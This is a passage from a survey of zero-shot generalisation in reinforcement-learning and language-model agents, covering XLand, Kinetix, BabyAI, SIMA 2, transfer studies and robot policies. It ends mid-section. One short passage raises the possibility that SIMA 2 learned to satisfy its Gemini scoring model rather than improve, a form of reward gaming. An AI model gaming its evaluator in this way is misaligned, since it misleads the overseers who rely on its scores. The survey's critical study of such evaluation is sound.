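
- the agent seldom gets a high return, so the task is not too easy;
- the agent usually beats the random policy by some margin, so the task is not too hard;
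- the random policy gets a low return, so the task requires purposeful action.

One possible setting rejects any task on which the agent earns more than 450 points in at least one of its ten episodes. Such a threshold may help early in training and hold the agent back later, so the thresholds change too. Stooke and colleagues trained several agents in parallel, each with its own thresholds, and regularly compared them on a validation set. When one agent did better than another, its weights and thresholds replaced the other's, with small random changes to the thresholds. Replacing this procedure, called population-based training, with fixed thresholds for each agent cut performance by about 20%, while removing task selection cut it by about 65%.

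### Five generations of agents

Training ran in five generations. For the first 4 billion steps of each new generation, the agents partly imitated the best agent of the previous one, which also joined the pool of co-players.

The first two generations trained with "self reward-play", in which the agent earns a point for making its goal true, then for making it false again, and so on. Under the ordinary reward, an agent earns points while its goal is true, so it has a reason to leave things alone once it is earning them and learns little about how to change the world. The agents trained with self reward-play scored at least something on most tasks but did not score highly. The remaining three generations trained on the ordinary reward.

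Agents that started from scratch earned some reward on 84% of tasks after 16 billion steps when trained with task selection and self reward-play, but learned nothing useful without them.

### What was withheld

The test set contains 1,678 pairs of a world and a game. Stooke and colleagues combined each pair with each of seven co-players, including one that does nothing and one that acts at random, which gave 11,746 tasks. They balanced the games by the number of options and relations and by how much the players' goals conflict.

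The training program rejected any world that matched a test world and any game that matched a test game, even if the objects had different colours. For example, if a test game was to hold the purple sphere against an opponent whose goal was to hold the yellow one, the agent could not practise the same game with the colours swapped.

Stooke and colleagues also wrote 42 tasks by hand and kept them out of training. These include versions of hide and seek, capture the flag and king of the hill, as well as physical puzzles such as stopping a sphere from rolling down a slope. Many involve situations that the task generator could produce only rarely or not at all.

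### Why percentiles instead of a mean

Some XLand goals are easy to keep true for most of an episode, while others can be true only for moments. If the best possible returns on two tasks are 800 and 10, an agent's average return depends almost entirely on the first task. Stooke and colleagues therefore divide an agent's return on each goal by the best return that a mixture of known agents achieves on it, measuring both against the least favourable co-players.

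Averaging these normalised scores would still hide failures. Consider two agents and ten tasks:

| Agent | Normalised scores | Mean | 10th percentile | 50th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 on all ten tasks | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| B | 1 on six tasks, 0 on four | 0.6 | 0 | 1 |

A mean score, such as the average over formulas in the temporal-logic benchmarks, cannot distinguish these agents, even though B fails completely on four tasks. The 10th percentile reveals B's failures because it is the score an agent reaches or exceeds on about 90% of tasks.

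Stooke and colleagues record every percentile from 0 to 50 and call one agent better than another only if it scores at least as high at all of them and higher at at least one. Neither A nor B is better by this rule, because A scores higher at the 10th percentile and B scores higher at the median. From the third generation onwards, they used the 10th percentile to choose the single agent that would teach the next generation, a criterion that would favour A. They ignore percentiles above 50 so that an agent cannot make up for widespread failure by excelling at a minority of tasks.

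### Results on the held-out tasks

The table gives the test results after the second generation, when self reward-play ended, and after the fifth.

| Measure | Generation 2 | Generation 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks with any reward | 91% | 95% |
| 10th percentile of normalised score | 23% | 82% |
| Median normalised score | 79% | 112% |

The share of tasks on which the agent earned any reward barely changed, while the 10th percentile score more than tripled. A single rewarded step out of 900 is enough to count as earning reward. The median can exceed 100% because test scores are relative to a fixed set of earlier agents. A median above 100% means the final agent beat those agents on the typical task, but it doesn't measure how close the final agent came to the best possible play.

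Stooke and colleagues examined the 5% of test tasks on which the agent earned no reward and concluded that a person could not solve them either. One had a physics bug, and the rest required the agent to make another player hold an object or stand on a particular floor.

The agent may have failed at these goals in the test set because they were impossible with the co-players available, but it also failed at the same kind of goal in a hand-written task where it was possible. In this task, called "Make Follow Easy", the co-player follows the agent, so the agent could lead it to the target floor by walking there. The agent never earned any reward.

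The agent earned some reward on 36 of the 42 hand-written tasks. Three of the six failed tasks required it to move another player, and two required it to use objects to climb to a higher floor or cross a gap. The sixth required it to take an indirect route to a cube it could see. The 36 successes include "Stay Where You Spawn", which rewards the agent for doing nothing. The average return over all 42 tasks was 585, which is at least 65% of the best possible average because no return can exceed 900. If the six failed tasks contributed 0, the other 36 averaged about 683.

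Stooke and colleagues selected some of these tasks and trained the agent for another 100 million steps on each, which took about 30 minutes. The average return rose from 39% to 77% of the maximum, while an agent trained from scratch for the same time reached 9%. After the extra training, the agent could solve "Make Follow Easy". Stooke and colleagues count these as fine-tuning results, separate from the zero-shot scores.

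### Trial and error, or an understood goal?

An agent can succeed at a new XLand task without knowing in advance how to do it. In one test, it had to place a black cube and a yellow cube near a purple one without putting the black and yellow cubes near each other. The solution is a line with purple in the middle. The agent pushed the cubes together, looked at them, and rearranged them several times. It reached the right arrangement after about 50 seconds and then stopped. Since reward accumulates at every step, holding the arrangement for the remaining 70 seconds would earn about 525 of the 900 points.

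Stooke and colleagues suggest that the agent falls back on this kind of experimenting when it cannot solve a task through understanding. The agent gets no reward signal during the episode, so to stop at the right moment it must still recognise that its goal is met. A simple classifier could tell from the network's internal activity, with at least 80% balanced accuracy, whether the agent was currently earning reward. When Stooke and colleagues changed the goal in the middle of an episode, which never happened in training, the agent did almost as well on 500 single-relation tasks as an agent that started afresh with the new goal.

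The evidence therefore suggests that the agent understands what its goal requires but often has to search for a way to achieve it. This search happens within a single episode, so the test still counts as zero-shot under Kirk and colleagues' definition. The score also depends on the time limit, because an agent with ten seconds instead of two minutes could not have shuffled the cubes until they met the goal.

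The examples of more sophisticated behaviour are less convincing. In one episode, the agent threw objects around until a slab landed against a higher floor, then froze the slab in place and used it as a ramp. Stooke and colleagues present this as tool use, but one of the agent's six failures was on a hand-written task that requires climbing with objects. In a game like rock-paper-scissors with coloured spheres, the agent faced an opponent who always wanted the yellow sphere. The agent stole that sphere instead of going for the purple one, which would have beaten yellow without a struggle.

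### How new were the held-out games?

With three options of three relations each, there are more than 10¹⁸ possible goals and 10³⁷ two-player games, so almost any complex game is new to the agent. However, the test games use the same 212 relations as the training games and come from a similar generator. The rule against matches excludes identical and recoloured games, but a training game could still differ from a test game by a single relation. The agent faces new combinations drawn from a distribution similar to the one used in training, as in the main test of LTL2Action.

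The test is weaker still for simple goals. The rule applies to whole games, which combine all the players' goals, but the agent receives only its own goal. There are 2 × 212 = 424 goals with a single relation, counting negations, and the agent probably practised nearly all of them over hundreds of thousands of games. In hide and seek, for example, the seeker's goal is "see the opponent". Stooke and colleagues acknowledge that the agent had received this goal in training, against opponents with goals other than hiding. The seeker therefore faced new opponent behaviour under a specification it had already seen.

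Some hand-written tasks differ much more from the training tasks, mainly in their worlds and co-players. One requires the agent to build a ramp across a chasm. The agent fell in and could not get out, and no training world had contained an inescapable place. The goal of getting near an object was a familiar kind, so this failure is evidence about generalisation to new surroundings. No test used a relation, colour or shape that was absent from training, so XLand provides no evidence about generalisation to new symbols.

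### The adaptive agent and XLand-MiniGrid

DeepMind built its next agent in this line, the adaptive agent of 2023, to learn over repeated trials of the same task. As with RL², any trial after the first benefits from practice, so the agent's improvement across trials measures few-shot adaptation.

DeepMind has not released XLand's code. XLand-MiniGrid is an open and much faster version that replaces the 3D world with a grid. Each of its tasks combines a goal, such as holding a certain object, with rules that turn one object into another when the agent interacts with it. In the standard setup, however, the agent receives neither the goal nor the rules and has to discover them by acting, as *State Trace Rationale As Auxiliary Task in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains. This setup therefore cannot test whether a policy understands a new task specification.

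*Memory or a Clock?* (2026) uses the environment with a fixed goal, always a red ball, and tests agents on unseen maps. *ARM-FM* (2025) also uses the environment, but adds the missing task structure by having foundation models write reward machines, which are automata that issue rewards as a task progresses. It reports zero-shot generalisation to further tasks.

### Kinetix: one goal in millions of scenes

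Unlike XLand, *Kinetix* (Matthews, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) uses the same goal in every scene. In a two-dimensional physics simulation, the agent must make a green shape touch a blue one but not a red one. Depending on the scene, this may involve driving a car, walking on jointed legs or landing a spacecraft. The agent trains on random scenes and then attempts 74 designed by people.

Kinetix also selects its training scenes automatically. If the agent solves a scene with probability p, the scene's learnability is

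p(1 − p)

Learnability is highest, at 0.25, when the agent succeeds half the time, and 0 when it always or never succeeds. Choosing scenes with high learnability serves much the same purpose as the three conditions in XLand, and it also removes the many random scenes that have no solution.

After 5 billion steps, the agent solved most of the small hand-designed scenes and fewer of the medium ones without further training. It improved only slowly and unevenly on the large ones. In one scene, a car has to back away from its target to gain enough speed for a jump. An agent trained only on that scene never reached the target in a billion steps, while the general agent reached it in about 5% of attempts. Matthews and colleagues stress that such cases were exceptional, occurring in only 2 of the 74 scenes.

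These are real zero-shot results, but the specification never changes, so they are evidence of generalisation to new surroundings. The hand-designed scenes are also ones the random generator could have produced. *Beyond Fixed Tasks* (2025) is closer to XLand because it selects tasks and levels together and tests agents on hand-designed task-level pairs.

Two studies looked at why training in Kinetix stalls. In one of them, *Preventing Learning Stagnation in PPO by Scaling to 1 Million Parallel Environments*, Beukman, Khetarpal and colleagues (2026) found that the standard setup stopped improving within 10 billion steps and then got worse. They kept performance rising for up to a trillion steps by running more than a million scenes in parallel, 512 times as many as before. Their main results come from scenes drawn at random from the training distribution, so they are better evidence of learning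 than of transfer to human designs.

Obando-Ceron, Mayor and colleagues (2026), in *Training Stability under Adaptive Curricula*, tested transfer in Kinetix. They found that Prioritized Level Replay, a widely used selection method, kept selecting large scenes that the agent had little chance of solving, while the network's weights grew and its value estimates became less reliable. Without changing the selection rule, they limited the size of the weights and changed how the network predicts values. The agents then solved more of the hand-designed scenes, including scenes of a different size from those in training. A low zero-shot score in Kinetix can therefore come from a network that has stopped learning well, even if the training tasks are varied enough.

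## Language-model agents in unfamiliar games

XLand left open whether a policy can handle symbols that never occurred in its training. A policy built on a pretrained language model has a better chance than one trained from scratch, because the model has already learned to predict the next word across an enormous collection of text. A vision-language model has also learned from images. If a household robot's policy starts from one of these models, it already has information about colanders from recipes, even if no command in reinforcement learning mentioned one. An experimenter can still withhold "Bring the colander" from reinforcement learning, but can no longer control everything the policy has learned about the task.

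### Commands with a known grammar

In *BabyAI*, Chevalier-Boisvert, Bahdanau and colleagues (2018) introduced a grid world with 19 levels of increasing difficulty, where an agent follows commands in a small artificial subset of English. The rooms contain boxes, balls, keys and doors in six colours. The main commands follow a few rules:

- A description is a colour and a noun, such as "red ball". Six colours and four nouns give 24 descriptions.
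- A simple command is "go to", "pick up" or "open" with one description, or "put … next to …" with two.
- A compound command joins simple ones with "then" or "after". "Pick up the blue ball then go to the red box" requires the same actions as "go to the red box after you pick up the blue ball".

An experimenter can withhold a particular colour–noun pair or kind of compound command from training and know exactly what is new in the test. The agent has six actions: turn left, turn right, go forward, pick up, drop and toggle, which opens doors. It sees only the squares in front of it and earns a reward when it completes the command, with more for finishing sooner.

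Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues concluded that the deep-learning methods of 2018 needed too much training data to learn a language of this kind efficiently.

### A language model as the policy

Carta, Romac and colleagues (2023), in *Grounding Large Language Models in Interactive Environments with Online Reinforcement Learning*, made a text version of BabyAI. The agent receives sentences such as "You see a yellow box 2 steps left and 1 step forward" instead of a picture. The policy is Flan-T5, a language model with 780 million parameters. Its prompt lists the possible actions, the goal, the last three observations and the last two actions. The model then calculates how likely each action's name is as a continuation of the prompt. For "turn left", ignoring the finer division of words into tokens, this is

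P(turn left | prompt) = P(turn | prompt) × P(left | prompt, turn)

Dividing each result by the total for all six actions gives the policy's probabilities. PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, then adjusts the model's weights according to the rewards.

Training lasted 1.5 million steps and mixed five kinds of task, each in a room with eight irrelevant objects. Flan-T5 began with a success rate of 0.11, slightly worse than random actions, and finished at 0.89. A version of the same network that kept only its pretrained word embeddings reached 0.17. Pretraining made learning much faster, but did not produce useful behaviour by itself.

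Carta and colleagues then froze the trained model and changed its world in several ways.

| What changed | Trained model | Random actions |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.89 | 0.15 |
| Goals with colour–noun pairs withheld from training goals | 0.87 | 0.15 |
| New real nouns, such as "tree" | 0.87 | 0.15 |
| Invented nouns and adjectives, such as "faze dax" | 0.88 | 0.15 |
| New sequence: pick up one object, then another | 0.12 | 0.05 |
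| Synonyms for the actions | 0.12 | 0.15 |
| "Go to" tasks entirely in French | 0.02 | 0.30 |

New object names had almost no effect. The paper's main text gives a 13% fall for invented words, but its detailed results show nearly none. This test is easier than it looks, because the room description contains the same words as the command. If the goal is a "faze dax" and the description lists a "faze dax" two steps to the left, the policy only has to match the words and follow the directions. A robot with a camera would instead have to connect the word to an image. Real nouns did no better than invented ones, so knowing what a tree is does not seem to have helped.

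The model scored much lower on the new sequence, but this is weak evidence about its ability to recombine known skills, because it had not mastered the skills involved. It succeeded in only 22% of attempts with "then" and 17% with "after" on the compound commands it had practised. The new sequence also requires the agent to drop the first object before picking up the second, which none of the practised commands required.

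The average of 0.89 hides this weakness because the averaging method gives more weight to tasks that the agent finishes quickly. If the five kinds of task counted equally, and the model were perfect at the other four, its average could be at most

(4 × 1 + 0.2) / 5 = 0.84

The synonym test renamed the actions, for example replacing "go forward" with "move ahead", but left the task specification unchanged. The trained model beat the untrained one, which scored 0.02, and Carta and colleagues infer that learning an action also improves the model's grasp of its synonyms. But an agent that acted at random did as well as the trained model. In French, the trained model did far worse than chance. The untrained model did too, scoring 0.03, so reinforcement learning neither caused this failure nor fixed it.

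Carta and colleagues also trained Flan-T5 to imitate a program that solves every "go to" task. The imitator's success rate fell from 0.73 to 0.63 with invented words, and the success rate of a model trained by reinforcement learning fell by a similar amount, from 0.82 to 0.74.

### SIMA: imitation in commercial video games

*Scaling Instructable Agents Across Many Simulated Worlds* (2024) introduced SIMA, a Google DeepMind agent that learned by imitating people playing commercial video games. It received the screen image and a short command, such as "go to the campfire", and operated the keyboard and mouse. According to *One Agent, Many Environments*, it completed 34% of its tasks in the space-exploration game *No Man's Sky*, while the players who supplied its training data completed 60%. It succeeded more than 1.5 times as often as agents trained on a single game, so training on other games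 evidently helped.

SIMA's visual networks were pretrained, but it learned language from scratch, using only the descriptions attached to its training gameplay. Any word missing from those descriptions was therefore new to it.

### How SIMA 2 works

In *SIMA 2*, the SIMA Team (2025) rebuilt the agent around Gemini Flash-Lite, a small and fast version of Google's Gemini model. SIMA 2 receives a stream of video frames, the user's instructions and its own earlier output, but has no access to the game's internal state. It outputs text, which a program converts into key presses, mouse clicks and mouse movements. This text can also include replies to the user and private reasoning.

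Training began with recordings of people playing. In some sessions, one person gave instructions while another played, so the instructions came before the actions they caused. The SIMA Team mixed the recordings with ordinary Gemini training data to preserve the model's general abilities, and used a larger Gemini model to add reasoning and dialogue to a small selection of them. The team then trained the model with reinforcement learning on tasks that each consisted of a saved game, an instruction and a way of checking the result.

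The agent trained in three research environments and seven commercial games, including *No Man's Sky*, the Viking survival game *Valheim* and *Goat Simulator 3*. The SIMA Team kept other games out of training and measured success in two of them, *Minecraft* and a newer Viking game, *ASKA*. They also tried the agent informally in the adventure game *The Gunk* and in photorealistic interactive worlds that the Genie 3 model generated from descriptions.

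In the research environments and *Minecraft*, a program checks success from the game's internal state. Commercial games generally do not expose that state, so a program looks for on-screen messages instead, such as a notice that the player has obtained wood. Some tasks also require the message to stay on screen for several seconds, or the agent to stop acting once it has finished, which makes accidental success less likely. When a program cannot determine success, five people rate each video.

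SiliconANGLE (2025) reported DeepMind's overall completion rates as 65% for SIMA 2, 31% for the original SIMA and 71% for people. The human figure must refer mainly to familiar games, since people playing the withheld games for the first time did far worse. The human players already had experience with the training games, but often failed in them because of tight time limits, some as short as three seconds.

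### New commands in known games

The tests in the training games always started from saved positions absent from the training data. The SIMA Team call these "held-out tasks", but they describe withholding only the starting positions, so a command such as "craft a stone axe" could occur in both training and testing. The 65% figure is therefore weak evidence of how well the agent follows new commands.

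The evidence that SIMA 2 can follow new kinds of commands consists of individual examples. When told to go to "the house colored like a ripe tomato", it inferred that this meant the red house and went there. It also followed commands in French, German and Chinese, although all its gameplay training was in English, and interpreted axe and tree emojis as an instruction to chop down a tree. In each case, the agent could use knowledge from Gemini, which the original SIMA lacked, to turn an unfamiliar instruction into a familiar one.

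SIMA 2's success with French appears to reverse Carta and colleagues' result. Gemini is a much more capable model than Flan-T5, but the tests also differed. Carta and colleagues translated the observations and actions as well as the command, whereas SIMA 2's screen and keyboard stayed the same.

In another demonstration, a user told the agent to do the opposite of every later instruction. A larger Gemini model interpreted the instructions and sent new commands to SIMA 2, which carried them out correctly. Robot policies have handled negation badly, so one successful session is not enough to show that the ability is reliable.

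### Known commands in new games

A new game has different images, menus and rules, even when the command is familiar. The original SIMA was trained to go to campfires but struggled to find one in *ASKA*. SIMA 2 spotted a campfire in the distance, walked to it and reported finding it. In *The Gunk*, SIMA 2 used the on-screen words "absorb" and "hold" to infer that it had to hold down the mouse button to use a suction tool unlike anything in its training games.

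In the *Minecraft* test, SIMA 2 completed tasks in 26 of 50 categories, compared with two for the original SIMA. This is not a success rate of 52%. Each task had 15 different starting configurations, and if one success is enough for a category to count, an agent that succeeds in only 5% of attempts would be expected to complete

50 × (1 − 0.95¹⁵) ≈ 27 categories

SIMA 2 beat the original SIMA by more than 10 percentage points in both withheld games, so its true average must have been above 5%.

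For comparison, the SIMA Team recruited people who played video games but had never played *Minecraft* or *ASKA*. On their first attempts, they completed about 19% of 16 sampled *Minecraft* tasks and 32% of 25 sampled *ASKA* tasks. The team take this as a sign that the agent is approaching a first-time player's level, but warn against a direct comparison. People more often ran out of time, while the agent explored badly. People also learned the basics of a game within two or three tasks, so only their first attempts could count.

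Some commands in the withheld games also named unfamiliar things, such as *ASKA*'s "rain collector". The results do not separate these from familiar commands, so it is unclear how much of the difficulty came from the unfamiliar words and how much from the unfamiliar game.

Gemini's knowledge is of little use without training in how to act. On the programmatic tests in the training environments, Gemini Flash-Lite without gameplay training succeeded in 3.2% of attempts, and the larger Gemini Pro in 7.0%, despite considerable work on their prompts. Gameplay training also lowered scores on other tasks. In relative terms, SIMA 2 scored 8% lower than its base model on a coding benchmark, 15% lower on mathematics and 20% lower on science questions. The SIMA Team describe these losses as minor, but the losses affect the general knowledge that the agent relies on in new games.

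SIMA 2 also struggles with tasks that require many steps, precise control or interpreting complicated 3D scenes. It can use only a short history, because a longer one would slow its reactions. Combat remained difficult even in the training games. Hunting a deer in *Valheim*, for example, requires approaching from downwind and then attacking quickly.

### Practice in a withheld game

SIMA 2 can also practise in a new game without human demonstrations. One Gemini model proposes tasks, another scores videos of the attempts from 0 to 100, and the agent trains on the results. A score above 50 counts as success. On a fixed set of tasks in *ASKA*, the agent initially succeeded on fewer than a quarter, and after several rounds of practice it succeeded on all of them. The later scores are not zero-shot, because the agent had adapted to the new tasks.

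The scoring model also supplied the training signal, so the agent may partly have learned to do what that model scores highly rather than to play better. The SIMA Team have some separate evidence that the agent did improve. When a person guided it through *ASKA*, the version that had practised got much further and built a shelter within an hour.

A similar experiment in Genie 3 is closer to a test of zero-shot generalisation. The agent practised only in generated city scenes, on tasks such as finding a lollipop in a sweet shop. Afterwards it also scored higher on most of the unpractised tasks in natural scenes, such as going to a red mushroom.

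### Does reinforcement learning transfer to other environments?

SIMA 2 trained in ten environments at once, on both human recordings and rewards, so its results in the withheld games cannot show what reinforcement learning contributed. Two 2026 studies isolate that contribution by training a language model in one text environment and testing it in others.

*Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (Xi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) used BabyAI and four other environments: WebShop, a simulated online shop; SearchQA, where the agent answers questions using a search engine; TextCraft, where it crafts *Minecraft* items; and ALFWorld, a household described in text. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-7B, an open language model with 7 billion parameters, as percentage-point changes from its score before training.

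| Trained in | Change there | Average change in the other four | Best transfer | Worst transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | +57.9 | +4.8 | BabyAI, +12.2 | ALFWorld, −2.4 |
| SearchQA | +14.9 | +5.9 | WebShop, +18.5 | ALFWorld, −9.8 |
| TextCraft | +47.3 | +6.7 | BabyAI, +11.0 | SearchQA, +1.0 |
| ALFWorld | +65.4 | +3.1 | BabyAI, +5.9 | SearchQA, −1.6 |
| BabyAI | +21.8 | −3.2 | TextCraft, +5.6 | WebShop, −18.3 |

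The model gained an average of 41 points in the environment where it trained and 3.4 points in other environments. The corresponding gains for a 3-billion-parameter version were 51 and 3.3 points. Across both models, scores fell in 12 of the 40 transfers.

New tasks in a familiar environment were much easier. When Xi and colleagues trained the larger model on only the easier WebShop tasks, its score on the harder ones rose from 17.4 to 77.5. Much of what it learned must have been specific to WebShop, such as how its pages work and which actions it accepts.

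The best transfer was from SearchQA to WebShop, which both involve searching. The original model tended to paste the whole shopping request into the search box, but after training in SearchQA it searched for the important details. Training in BabyAI cut the WebShop score from 28.6 to 10.3. Xi and colleagues attribute this drop to their version of BabyAI, which lists the valid actions at every step. The model came to depend on that list and then chose badly in WebShop, which doesn't provide one. Its difficulty was with the interface, and the shopping requests may have been no harder for it to understand than before.

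Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, found mostly negative transfer. They trained Llama-3.1-8B, a model of similar size, in WebShop, ALFWorld, a simulated science laboratory called SciWorld, or Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. In their main comparison of all four, success in the trained environment rose by an average of 36 percentage points, while all 12 scores in other environments fell. The average fall was about 4 points. (The paper gives two different figures for one of the twelve, and the lower one would make it about 5.)

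Part of this loss is forgetting. Before reinforcement learning, Liu and colleagues had trained the model on examples from WebShop, ALFWorld and SciWorld, because it could otherwise do almost nothing in some of them. These three environments were therefore not new to the model in the tests, and it could lose what it had learned from the examples. Xi and colleagues started from a standard model, which could more easily gain from learning how to act in any text environment. This may explain why their average was positive.

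Forgetting cannot explain every loss, though. Liu and colleagues also tested a model that had previously been trained as an agent only briefly, and only in WebShop. After further training in WebShop, its success rate in ALFWorld dropped from 25.8% to 10.8%.

Realistic training environments did not transfer best. Training on Sokoban, an abstract puzzle, harmed other skills less than training on ALFWorld's household chores. Liu and colleagues suggest that good training environments have long observations and require long plans, but they treat this as tentative because they had only four environments.

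They tested part of the idea by adding irrelevant text to the training observations, such as telling an agent in a kitchen that the wall was blue. For the model trained in WebShop, this raised average success in the other three environments from 13.3% to 17.7%. Average success had been 18.0% before any reinforcement learning, so the extra text prevented most of the decline but produced no positive transfer.

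### Games that the model already knows from text

The SIMA Team chose *Minecraft* partly because so much has been written about it, which let them test whether the agent could use Gemini's knowledge of the game. They chose *ASKA* because little had been written about it, as it only went on sale in June 2024. But that was well over a year before the paper appeared, so Gemini's training data may include some text about it. *ASKA* also shares its Viking setting and many of its activities with *Valheim*, one of the training games. The Genie 3 scenes were certainly new, but they showed familiar things such as streets and mushrooms.

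What a model has learned from text also complicates claims about transfer outside games. *From Pixels to Digital Agents* (2026) reports strong positive transfer in mathematics, code and science, and attributes it to the large amount of pretraining text on those subjects. Reinforcement learning in such fields may mostly bring out knowledge the model already has.

*From Atari to EVE Online* (Moufarek and Bolton, August 2026) still presented SIMA 2 as DeepMind's general game-playing agent. It also described a research partnership that begins with an offline copy of *EVE Online*, a space game that requires planning over weeks or longer. *Genie 4* (Hadsell, Rivas and Qi, October 2026) announced a successor to Genie 3 with sound and better physics. The successor could supply more varied unseen worlds.

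In *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft*, Faldor, Singh and Raileanu (2026) gave four agents a single goal in a newly generated world, to defeat the Ender Dragon, the game's final opponent. The agents had no special training for *Minecraft*. They controlled their characters by writing programs, 2,783 in total, and shared what they learned. They killed the dragon after 27 hours and 605 deaths.

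These agents sustained a plan over thousands of steps, which SIMA 2 could not do. However, they acted by writing code for an existing *Minecraft* library rather than using a keyboard and mouse. Games researcher Julian Togelius calls playing in real time from images alone "hard mode", as quoted in *Google DeepMind is using Gemini to train agents inside Goat Simulator 3*.

The run also allowed a lot of trial and error within one attempt, as XLand does on a much smaller scale. The world was new, but many existing guides explain which items to collect, and in what order, to reach the dragon. The result shows that the agents could carry out a very long task, but not how much of the plan they worked out themselves. Testing them on a version of *Minecraft* with renamed items and different recipes would help to settle that.

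## Robot manipulation with new commands

A robot arm's policy may interpret a new command correctly and still be unable to carry it out, because the arm has to produce the movement itself. In a video game, the agent presses a key and the game produces the movement. Researchers have specified new tasks for robots by letting the robot practise, by showing it a demonstration, and by giving it a command in words, but only the last of these can be zero-shot.

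### Meta-World allows practice

*Meta-World* (Yu, Quillen and colleagues, 2019) introduced what became the standard set of tasks for multi-task reinforcement learning with robot arms. It contains 50 tasks for a simulated arm at a table, such as opening a drawer, pressing a button and inserting a peg. At each step the policy receives 39 numbers, mainly the positions of the gripper, one or two objects and the goal. It outputs four numbers, three for the gripper's movement and one for the force of its fingers. An attempt usually counts as a success if the object ends up within a few centimetres of the goal.

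The positions of objects and goals also vary within each task. For some positions, closing a drawer is nearly the same task as pushing a block, and Yu and colleagues hoped such overlaps would help policies transfer what they learn.

Two of the benchmark's tests, MT10 and MT50, train and score a policy on the same 10 or 50 tasks. The task specification is usually a row of zeros with a single 1 that marks the current task. A new task would have no position in that row, which is the problem Beck and colleagues described with "task 17".

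ML10 and ML45 do withhold tasks. The agent trains on 10 or 45 tasks and is then tested on five others, but it receives no task specification and has to work out what to do from experience. *Meta-World+* (McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues, 2025), a revised version of the benchmark, let the agent practise each new task for ten episodes before scoring began. Yu and colleagues call these tests few-shot adaptation, so a high score on them is not evidence of zero-shot generalisation. The table gives Yu and colleagues' original success rates.

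| Method | ML10, training tasks | ML10, held-out tasks | ML45, training tasks | ML45, held-out tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAML | 44.4% | 31.6% | 40.7% | 39.9% |
| RL² | 86.9% | 35.8% | 70.0% | 33.3% |
| PEARL | 23.2% | 13.0% | 14.5% | 22.0% |

PEARL summarises its practice episodes in a vector that describes the task. It learned so little in training on ML45 that its generalisation gap is negative, meaning it scored higher on the held-out tasks than on the training tasks. ML45 has only five held-out tasks, so mastering one more would raise a score by 20 points. Yu and colleagues also chose training tasks that resembled the test tasks.

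*Evaluating Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning on MetaWorld ML10 Benchmark* (2025) found a marked gap between MAML's performance before and after it adapted to a task. Its performance levelled off on the test tasks but kept improving on the training tasks. ML10 and ML45 are still used as few-shot tests, for example in *METTA* (2026).

Another reason to treat older Meta-World scores with care is that the benchmark's reward functions changed at some point without documentation. In the pick-and-place task, the reward for success fell from about 1,200 per step to 10. McLean and colleagues trained one method, Soft Modularization, on MT10 with each version, and it succeeded in 71.4% of attempts with the old rewards and 84.9% with the new ones. In papers that compared methods across versions, the differences in scores therefore partly reflect the change in rewards.

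### Demonstrations as task specifications

Some policies receive a recorded example of the task instead of practising it. Many of them build on the Decision Transformer, a network that predicts the next action from recent states and actions and a target for the remaining reward. Prompt-DT puts a short demonstration of the task before this input, like a worked example in a language model's prompt. The weights stay frozen, but the policy has been shown how to do the task.

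Two papers from 2026 distinguish zero-shot from few-shot differently. Instead of using a fixed demonstration, *DaCe-DT* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) searches a library of recorded segments at every step and gives the policy the one most similar to the current situation as its prompt. For unseen tasks, Wang and colleagues built the library from a small set of expert segments. Each task has its own library, so these segments appear to be demonstrations of the test task. They call the test zero-shot because it requires no training.

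*Language Model Augmented Decision Transformer for Multi-Task Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes LaMA-DT, a system whose policy is a language model that receives an English description of the task. For an unseen task, LaMA-DT also gets a small set of recorded trajectories. It first uses these recordings to update small added layers, then generates more trajectories and trains its policy on both sets. Zhao and colleagues call this few-shot.

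The two results are labelled differently because only LaMA-DT changes its weights at test time. But a zero-shot test rules out demonstrations as well as weight changes, and both methods use demonstrations, so neither result qualifies. DaCe-DT's high reported scores on Meta-World itself, such as 88.4% on all 50 tasks, are for tasks it trained on.

The unseen tasks that the two papers share are not very new either. Simulated animals must run in a given direction or at a given speed. Zhao and colleagues train the four-legged "ant" on 45 directions and test it on five others, so most of the test is probably interpolation. The scores cannot be compared across the papers. On the task of running forwards or backwards, Prompt-DT scored 935 in Wang and colleagues' test and 577 in Zhao and colleagues'.

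Zhao and colleagues also tested 30 Meta-World tasks with altered descriptions, on tasks that the policy had trained on.

| Description of the task | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Full description | 69.8% |
| Shortened paraphrase | 67.9% |
| Learned label instead of words | 61.0% |
| Task name only | 55.5% |
| Full description with typing and grammar errors | 49.6% |
| The same text for every task | 40.4% |

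The last row is the most important for judging other robots. The policy still succeeded in two attempts out of five when it wasn't told which task to do, presumably because it could often infer the task from the positions of the objects and the goal.

### From words to movements

Policies that follow commands in words need no practice or demonstrations of a new task. Google's BC-Z (2021), an early example, learned about 100 tasks by imitating people and then carried out 24 tasks withheld from training with an average success rate of 44%. RT-2 (2023), one of the first vision-language-action models, started from a pretrained vision-language model. It could follow the command "move coke can to Taylor Swift" because it had learned what the singer looks like from web data and how to move a can from robot data.

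The open model OpenVLA turns movements into text the same way RT-2 does. It divides the range of each number in an action, such as the distance to move left or right, into 256 intervals. Each interval gets its own symbol, which replaces one of the least-used entries in the language model's vocabulary. Given a camera image and a command, the model predicts the next action as it would predict the next words of a sentence. The model learns from demonstrations, usually recorded while people operate the robot by remote control.

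This design gives the robot the vision-language model's knowledge of objects and words, but much less knowledge of how to move. Ye, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies*, argue that because these models were pretrained on still images, they fail at a command such as "untie the shoelace" if their robot data contain no such motion. Of the household examples, they should therefore manage "bring the colander" better than "open the jar".

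### DreamZero: predicting the video along with the action

Ye and colleagues' own model, DreamZero, starts from a video generator with 14 billion parameters. It predicts what the robot's cameras will record over the next 1.6 seconds together with the actions that will bring this about. In simplified form, the prediction has two parts:

P(video, actions | past, command) = P(video | past, command) × P(actions | past, video)

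The first part is ordinary video generation, so the model can draw on its training on web videos. The second part works out which movements would produce the predicted video, and it does not depend on the command. A new command should therefore mostly require the model to generate a new video, while the link between video and movement can stay the same. DreamZero trains a single network for both parts, so nothing in the network enforces this division.

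The training method is called flow matching. It takes a recorded piece of video with its actions, x₁, and mixes it with random noise, x₀:

xₜ = t·x₁ + (1 − t)·x₀

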